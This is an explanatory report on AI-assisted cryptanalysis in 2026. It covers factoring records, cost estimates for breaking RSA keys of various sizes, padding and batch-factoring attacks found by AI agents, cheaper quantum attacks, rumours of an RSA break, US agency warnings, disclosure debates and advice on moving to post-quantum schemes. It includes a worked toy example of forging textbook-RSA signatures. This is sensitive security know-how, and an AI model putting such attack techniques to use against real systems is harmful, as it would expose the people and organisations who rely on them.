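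The number field sieve does this on a huge scale with more complicated arithmetic. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition used it to factor RSA-260, a public challenge number with 260 digits (862 bits). Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the search produced 8.3 billion distinct relations, the equivalents of "41² leaves 32". Finding the right combination meant solving a system of equations with about 656 million rows.

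The calculation took about two weeks and used about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day). Lu put the cost at about $414,000. AI programming agents helped him adapt existing software to graphics chips and tune it. He estimates that the search for relations became about ten times cheaper than with the best publicly known version. He stresses that he did not use a new mathematical attack.

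Later that month, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used a known method to factor an 896-bit (270-digit) challenge number, with help from Claude and up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). Weis said the result doesn't affect 2,048-bit RSA keys.

#### From 896 bits to 2,048

The work that the number field sieve needs to factor a number N is roughly

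exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. This leaves out lower-order terms, so it is better for comparing sizes than for predicting an exact cost. For 896 bits, the expression in the brackets is about 56.7, and for 2,048 bits it is about 81.0. The difference of 24.3 means that 2,048 bits needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁰, or 35 billion, times as much work.

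The costs below scale up the $414,000 that Lu estimated for RSA-260.

| Key size | Work compared with 896 bits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | 0.4 times | $414,000 |
| 896 bits | 1 | $1.1 million |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | $32 million |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | $37 quadrillion |

The last figure is about 300 times the world's annual economic output. If AI agents made the whole calculation ten times cheaper again, it would still cost 30 times that output. Breaking 2,048-bit RSA on ordinary computers therefore needs a much better method, not just better programming. A government could, however, afford to factor a 1,024-bit key.

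### Weaknesses around 1,024-bit keys

An attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to misuse it. In textbook RSA, the simplest form, the owner signs a number by raising it to the power of the private key, dividing by the first public number and keeping the remainder. With the toy key from earlier (public numbers 55 and 3, private key 27), the signature on 2 is 18, and the signature on 3 is 42. Multiplying 18 by 42 and dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 41, which is a valid signature on 6. Someone who has the signatures on 2 and 3 can therefore forge one on 6 without knowing the private key.

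In September 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria described a faster attack on textbook RSA. It cuts the work from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁵ steps for 1,024-bit keys and from 2¹¹² to 2⁹⁰ for 2,048-bit keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. But the key's owner must first be made to process billions of numbers chosen by the attacker, which a well-run service would notice. Ordinary website certificates don't use textbook RSA, though some privacy services and security devices do.

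Signature schemes usually prevent forgeries by adding padding, a pattern that every valid message must contain. The product of two padded messages will almost never contain the pattern, so the trick with 2 and 3 fails. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, found that one old kind of padding does not give this protection. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, describes two results announced in November:

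- **Fixed padding.** Some signature systems add the same data to every message. If an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, forging a signature is no harder than it would be without padding. The new attack is 1,600 times faster than the best earlier one for 1,024-bit keys. In a test, it needed less than a thousandth of the computing power required to factor the key.
- **Factoring in batches.** An attacker who wants to factor many keys of the same length can share part of the work between them. The agents found a way to make each additional 1,024-bit key about 30 times cheaper than with earlier batch methods.

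The first result is a flaw in how some systems prepare messages, and it doesn't reveal the two primes. The second does concern factoring, but the attack was already possible in principle, and the result helps only an attacker who can spread the computation over many targets. Neither threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more. The results reported in the article don't support its headline claim that the agents broke the old encryption "in seconds".

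These findings still matter for old equipment. At $32 million per key, few 1,024-bit keys would be worth factoring. If an attacker can forge signatures for a small fraction of that, or spread the cost over thousands of devices, many more keys become worthwhile targets.

### Making the quantum attack cheaper

Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in theory, so the remaining question is how large a quantum computer it needs. Researchers measure that size in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Real qubits are error-prone, and a useful machine has to use most of them to correct errors in the others.

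For several years, the standard estimate was that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, as Jacobs reports in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. IBM's Condor, one of the largest quantum computers at the time, had 1,121 qubits.

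In March 2026, Google announced a faster quantum attack on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. It withheld the algorithm to avoid helping attackers, but published a proof that it exists. The start-up Oratomic then estimated that about 10,000 neutral-atom qubits might be enough to break P-256, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026). This estimate isn't directly comparable with Gidney's, which is for a different scheme and type of machine.

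Cloudflare attributes the shorter timeline to neutral-atom machines that are easier to scale up than expected, better error correction and the attack on P-256 that needs fewer resources. These are advances in quantum computing, though AI tools may have played a part in them.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that a paper of 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimisation to make the quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient. Models are well suited to this work. A quantum attack is a long list of elementary operations, and a program can check whether a shorter list gives the same result, so a model can try thousands of variations without a person reviewing each one.

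An attacker can't use a more efficient design without a machine to run it on, but the design reduces the size of the machine that engineers have to build. MeriTalk reports that US agencies must switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

### What proofs in pure mathematics do for a code-breaker

In 2026, AI companies also announced proofs of famous conjectures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* lists AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP. Neither proof would provide a way to factor numbers, though some people took such announcements as a sign that encryption would be broken next.

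The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from the estimate given by a smooth formula. Knowing roughly how many primes there are doesn't tell an attacker which two someone multiplied. Mathematicians have for decades analysed algorithms on the assumption that the hypothesis is true. If it made a fast factoring method possible, that method would work today, whether or not anyone had proved the hypothesis.

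VP ≠ VNP is the conjecture that certain calculations are hard. Given a square grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, one can calculate ad − bc or ad + bc, and both patterns extend to larger grids. A computer can quickly calculate the version with minus signs even for a grid with thousands of rows, but nobody has found a quick way to calculate the version with only plus signs. The conjecture implies that no short sequence of additions and multiplications will do it. A proof would rule out some shortcuts, which would not help an attacker. It would not show that factoring is hard either, because factoring is a different problem.

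It is unclear how far anyone has checked this work. Tom's Hardware reports that none of these proofs has been verified and that verifying them will take enormous effort. CIRG, however, refers without reservation to OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another of the year's AI results.

#### A proof about factoring itself

Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports Google's claim that Cogentic, a system of agents built on Gemini 4, improved a 1992 guarantee on how long factoring can take. The number field sieve is faster in practice than the 1992 guarantee, but nobody has proved that it always will be. According to Google, its researchers supplied only the first instruction, and the system produced the proof and a Lean version of it. The Lean files were still unpublished when Exame reported the claim on 25 November.

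The new guarantee has the same form as the formula for the number field sieve, but with 105 in place of 1.923. Leaving out lower-order terms again, the 1992 guarantee for a 2,048-bit number is about 10⁴⁴ steps, and the new one is about 10¹⁹²¹. Trying every possible divisor would take about 10³⁰⁸. The new guarantee is better than the 1992 one only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits, each of which would take more than seven terabytes to store.

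A method for breaking encryption could be useless in practice even if its work grows only as a fixed power of the key length. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* gives the example of a hypothetical method that needs n¹⁰ steps for a number of n bits. For 2,048 bits, that would take about 41 million years on a machine performing a billion billion operations per second. Knodel makes the same point about P = NP, the claim that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Even if it were true, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficient the solutions were.

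#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI's refutation is more relevant to encryption than the other proofs because it shows that a problem is easier than expected. The refuted hypothesis concerns puzzles in which someone has to set many switches on or off so that a long list of simple conditions all hold. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case. Many other problems can be translated into such puzzles, so a faster way to solve the puzzles can also speed up solving those problems.

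In a footnote, CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that already use OpenAI's result and are separate from Anthropic's. They run on ordinary computers, so attackers would not have to wait for a quantum machine. CIRG describes their running time as "slightly subexponential", so the work still grows almost as fast as before. Like Anthropic's algorithm, they could be faster only at sizes nobody uses. CIRG took these attacks into account when it advised continuing the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

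## Claims about broken encryption that rest on no published result

In the last week of November 2026, a rumour spread that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA. No company had said so, and nobody had published a method or a factored key. On 2 December, the US government announced that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting encryption in use, but it did not describe them. Because no paper has been published, outsiders can only ask what each speaker had seen and whether the speaker's advice is consistent with the claim.

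### The RSA rumour

America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a page that tracks the claim, traces it to speculation in October about the AI companies' mathematical proofs but names no source for it.

The best-known person to repeat the rumour was Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who used to work at OpenAI. On 24 November, according to Tom's Hardware, he commented on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that one or both labs had "Factoring in P", which means a factoring method whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number's length. He said he didn't know how much to believe, and he later crossed the comment out.

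A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the labs had one or more "bombshells" in cryptography. He was much less sure what they were, and worried that people had garbled the details as in "a game of Telephone".

On 27 November, he wrote that he had "specific information" about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis. America 2.0 quotes him as writing that it would "not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". He had no specific information about anything more dangerous, so the only result he knew much about was not a practical break of RSA.

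Charles Guillemet, technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, had heard of supposed breakthroughs in factoring, elliptic curves and Ring-LWE (a structured form of learning with errors), according to CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is ‘Virtually Certain’ OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography ‘Bombshells’*. The Ring-LWE claim turned out to be partly true, because Anthropic's lattice attack, though impractical, applies to some versions of Ring-LWE.

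Anthropic had shown those results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Perhaps "a lab has a new attack on public-key encryption" became "a lab has broken RSA" as people repeated it. That would explain the rumour even if nobody had broken RSA, but it doesn't rule out a second, unpublished discovery.

On 28 November, the app developer Franz Bruckhoff posted that he had heard a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". Musk owns an AI company and may well know people at its rivals, but he didn't claim to have seen any evidence. The people he heard it from could also have shared a single source.

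That weekend, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis shared a link to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's website. The site listed 21 well-known cryptographers, advice on "how to disclose a break" and a "Forthcoming statement" on an unspecified subject. Readers could reasonably infer that a significant result was coming, but nothing on the page connected it with RSA. Knodel finds it ironic that a group set up to give measured guidance added to the speculation. On 29 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that no public evidence had confirmed a practical break.

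Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, then said its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claims about RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes this accurately, but the article's headline says the agency had warned that RSA "May Have Been Cracked". An agency has to look into such a widespread claim even if it thinks the claim is probably false. Two days later, the BSI told AFP that "it cannot be ruled out" that AI could undermine current encryption, according to The Standard. Nobody has proved that RSA is secure, so the agency could have said the same before the rumour began.

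### The Q* letter of 2023

A similar rumour had circulated three years earlier. In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). Q* could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. An anonymous letter, supposedly leaked from OpenAI, then appeared online. It claimed that a model had decrypted a message protected by AES-192 (AES with a 192-bit key) using only the encrypted text.

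Nobody has shown that the letter was genuine, and later results make its claim about AES-192 even harder to believe. In 2026, a far more capable model only sped up an impractical attack on a seven-round version of AES, while the full AES-192 has 12 rounds. The RSA rumour was more plausible because, by the time it appeared, models had found real weaknesses in public-key schemes, including HAWK.

Anyone who could do what either rumour claimed could easily prove it. For AES, an outsider could encrypt a random message and ask the claimant to decrypt it. For RSA, the claimant could publish the two prime factors of a public 617-digit challenge number, also called RSA-2048, which nobody has factored in more than 20 years. Anyone could check the primes by multiplying them, and they would reveal nothing about the method. Neither rumour came with any evidence of this kind. That doesn't prove that no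 break exists, because a company might hold back for fear of causing a panic.

### The US statements of 2 December

The official claims deserve more weight, because the agencies say the companies told them about the discoveries directly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes two announcements. In the first, the NSA, the US cyber security agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

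In the second announcement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It called the new discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat".

The two announcements are compatible. Military secrets may have to stay secret for decades, so a weakness that nobody can exploit until 2035 would already be a significant threat to them. The phrase "immediate and widespread" also allows for a threat that is only one of the two, such as criminals being able to attack a few old systems now, or most systems becoming vulnerable in several years.

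It is unclear whether the NSA's warning concerns anything unpublished. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the agency named no companies or algorithms and didn't say whether the disclosures went beyond what was already public. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an anonymous US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from Anthropic's. That remark excludes only Anthropic's lattice papers. The warning could still concern the attacks Google DeepMind announced in November on an old signature format and on 1,024-bit RSA keys, which also affect "some" systems in use.

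AI companies had briefed Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, so he knew more than most. His advice to assume that the discoveries affect RSA and elliptic curves is the most specific public hint. But that advice doesn't describe a result, and Cloudflare and the government already wanted everyone to replace those schemes. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, Prince also said that some things are worse than cracking RSA-2048. Thezvi put off covering the story in full until the situation was clearer.

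Experts disagreed about the tone of the warning more than its content. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, told the Journal that it was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption said the government was not claiming that encryption was broken. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly.

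### What the undisclosed discoveries could be

At least four explanations are possible. Several companies made disclosures, so more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast attack on RSA or elliptic curves using ordinary computers | Prince's remark | The joint statement and the advice on RSA key sizes | The factors of the RSA-2048 challenge number |
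| A smaller improvement on ordinary computers | Prince's remark and the advice on key sizes | No published attack of this kind threatens 2,048-bit keys | An estimate of the attack's cost at each key size |
| A cheaper quantum attack | The advice to adopt post-quantum schemes | The NSA lists quantum computing as a separate concern | Whether the attack needs a quantum computer |
| A flaw in particular products | The word "some" in the joint statement | A patch would usually be a better remedy than a new scheme | Urgent updates or replacement keys for those products |

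The best clue about a fast attack is the NSA's guidance, which suggests larger versions of established schemes, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. The rough formula for the number field sieve's work implies that a 3,072-bit number is about four million times as hard to factor as a 2,048-bit one. With a method whose work grew as the cube of the key length, it would be only about 3.4 times as hard (1.5³). If the NSA knew of such a method and it was practical to run, longer keys would give almost no protection.

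However, the guidance may just repeat an old rule. The NSA has asked for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits on its most sensitive systems since the mid-2010s. It also told operators to remove several methods it had never approved for those systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA doesn't call any of these methods broken or weakened in the guidance. An agency trying to keep an attack secret would avoid changing its advice in a way that revealed which scheme was vulnerable. The guidance is therefore some evidence against a fast attack, but not strong evidence.

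The guidance also keeps ML-KEM and ML-DSA as the schemes to adopt. The NSA would expose its own networks if it recommended them while knowing of a practical attack, so the undisclosed discoveries probably don't include one.

Product flaws have exposed private keys before. In 2012, researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had generated them with too little randomness. In 2017, other researchers found that Infineon chips produced RSA keys that were practical to factor, including some 2,048-bit ones. America 2.0 notes that an AI system could find more flaws like these even if the mathematics of RSA remained sound.

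The evidence suggests that a smaller improvement, a quantum attack that needs fewer resources, or a flaw in particular products is more likely than the collapse of RSA. It doesn't clearly show which of those three is most likely.

### Whether to publish an attack on a cipher

Researchers usually keep a software flaw private until the maintainers have had time to patch it, but this works less well for a widely used cipher. Replacing RSA will take until the 2030s, and a company that finds a way to break it can't count on keeping that secret for so long.

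Delay still has advantages. It gave HAWK's designers several weeks to check Anthropic's attack before the public saw it. A working attack on RSA would be far more dangerous, since criminals could use it immediately. The Standard, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". But his instruction doesn't bind other companies or foreign governments, which could find the same attack and keep it secret. CIRG instead wants AI companies to help test the encryption that people rely on.

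The main drawback of secrecy is that few people can look for mistakes. On 31 July 2026, a researcher named Simon published a claim that, if true, would have undermined the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA against quantum computers. Three other researchers refuted it by 15 August, according to Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing encryption keys. If a company had shared the same claim only with officials, the claim might have led to a secret warning and a hasty change of policy. CIRG published an assessment of Anthropic's lattice results, but no outside group has published one of the discoveries behind the NSA's warning.

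Secrets can also be stolen or leak through small clues. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have themselves proved vulnerable to hacking, so a thief might get a new attack before the public hears of it. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the lattice paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Although nobody can run a good hash function backwards, anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess titles until one matched. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it.

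The case for keeping theoretical results secret is weak. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, saw little reason for Anthropic to hold back a discovery with no immediate effect on security. Tom's Hardware reports that Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the AI companies' silence had turned the episode into "a clown show". Knodel puts more of the blame on commentators who didn't wait for the announcement. Both have a point, but Anthropic could have stopped much of the speculation by saying in one sentence that its result did not concern RSA.

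Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, suggested a compromise for practical attacks, in which a company would announce that the attack exists, withhold the details and give everyone time to switch. Google did something similar in March. It used what Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* calls a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it had a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curves without revealing the attack. Such a proof lets others trust the claim, but it doesn't keep everything secret. Rivals still learn that an attack exists, which gives them a reason to pay for a search, and the one that found HAWK's weakness cost only about $100,000.

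#### Commercial interests

Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public for the first time when it announced the lattice results. A company whose models can threaten encryption, even if only in theory, may impress investors and customers. But Anthropic stressed in the announcement that the results had no practical consequences, which a company that only wanted to look dangerous would not do.

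On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed a rapid move to post-quantum encryption. Some of them sell the cloud and security services that their customers would use to make the change, but CIRG's cryptographers, who have less to gain, also recommend continuing the move.

### What organisations should do now

The advice is the same under all four explanations, except that a product flaw would also need a patch. Organisations should find out where they use RSA and elliptic curves, replace them with post-quantum or hybrid schemes, and make the next replacement easier. The NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately.

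The most urgent problem is traffic that an eavesdropper records now and decrypts later. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for it. If data must stay secret for x years, switching encryption schemes takes y years, and a practical attack is z years away, some data will be exposed if x + y is greater than z. For example, suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, and it needs 5 years to switch. The last records it sends under the old scheme need protection until year 25. If an attack arrives in year 15, an eavesdropper can read those records 10 years too early. A secret discovery may have made z smaller, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

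Switching protects only messages sent afterwards, so waiting for proof of a break is risky. Signatures are less urgent, because someone who learns to forge them in 2035 can't use that ability to log in to a bank in 2026, but equipment with a permanent key for checking software updates is an exception. Sabin reports the NSA's warning that some devices keep the same protections for their whole working life, so buying the wrong ones now could mean replacing them later.

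Cryptographic agility is the ability to swap one encryption scheme for another quickly. A program that gets the organisation's currently approved scheme from a shared library can switch after one update. If every application and device contains its own encryption code, someone has to update each one separately, which is why, as MeriTalk explains, such changes can take years. Agility also has a risk, because an attacker may be able to trick a system that still accepts the old scheme into using it. Organisations therefore eventually have to remove the old scheme.

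The ability to switch cryptographic algorithms easily is of little use without a good replacement. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both depend on structured lattices, so CIRG wants NIST to approve more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

Some people doubt the urgency. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) calls the rumours irresponsible and isn't frightened by quantum computers, which he says have never factored a number larger than 15. A useful quantum computer may be far off or impossible, but the NSA's warning is partly about AI, and an attack that runs on ordinary computers would not have to wait for quantum hardware. Jeffrey Hoffstein, a pioneer of lattice encryption, told AFP that banks met his calls with "a big yawn".

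Governments had already set deadlines before the rumour began. The British dates are guidance that the National Cyber Security Centre published in 2025.

| Country | Deadline | What should be finished |
|---|---|---|
| United States | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement on federal agencies' most important systems |
| United States | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures on the same systems |
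| United States | 2035 | Remaining federal systems |
| United Kingdom | 2028 | A survey of vulnerable encryption and a plan to replace it |
| United Kingdom | 2031 | The most important replacements |
| United Kingdom | 2035 | All remaining replacements |

NIST plans to discourage the use of RSA after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. Google recommends finishing the move away from RSA by 2029. Officials chose these dates mainly with quantum computers in mind. If one of the undisclosed attacks runs on ordinary computers, the dates may be too late, but only people who have seen the attack can judge how soon it might become practical.
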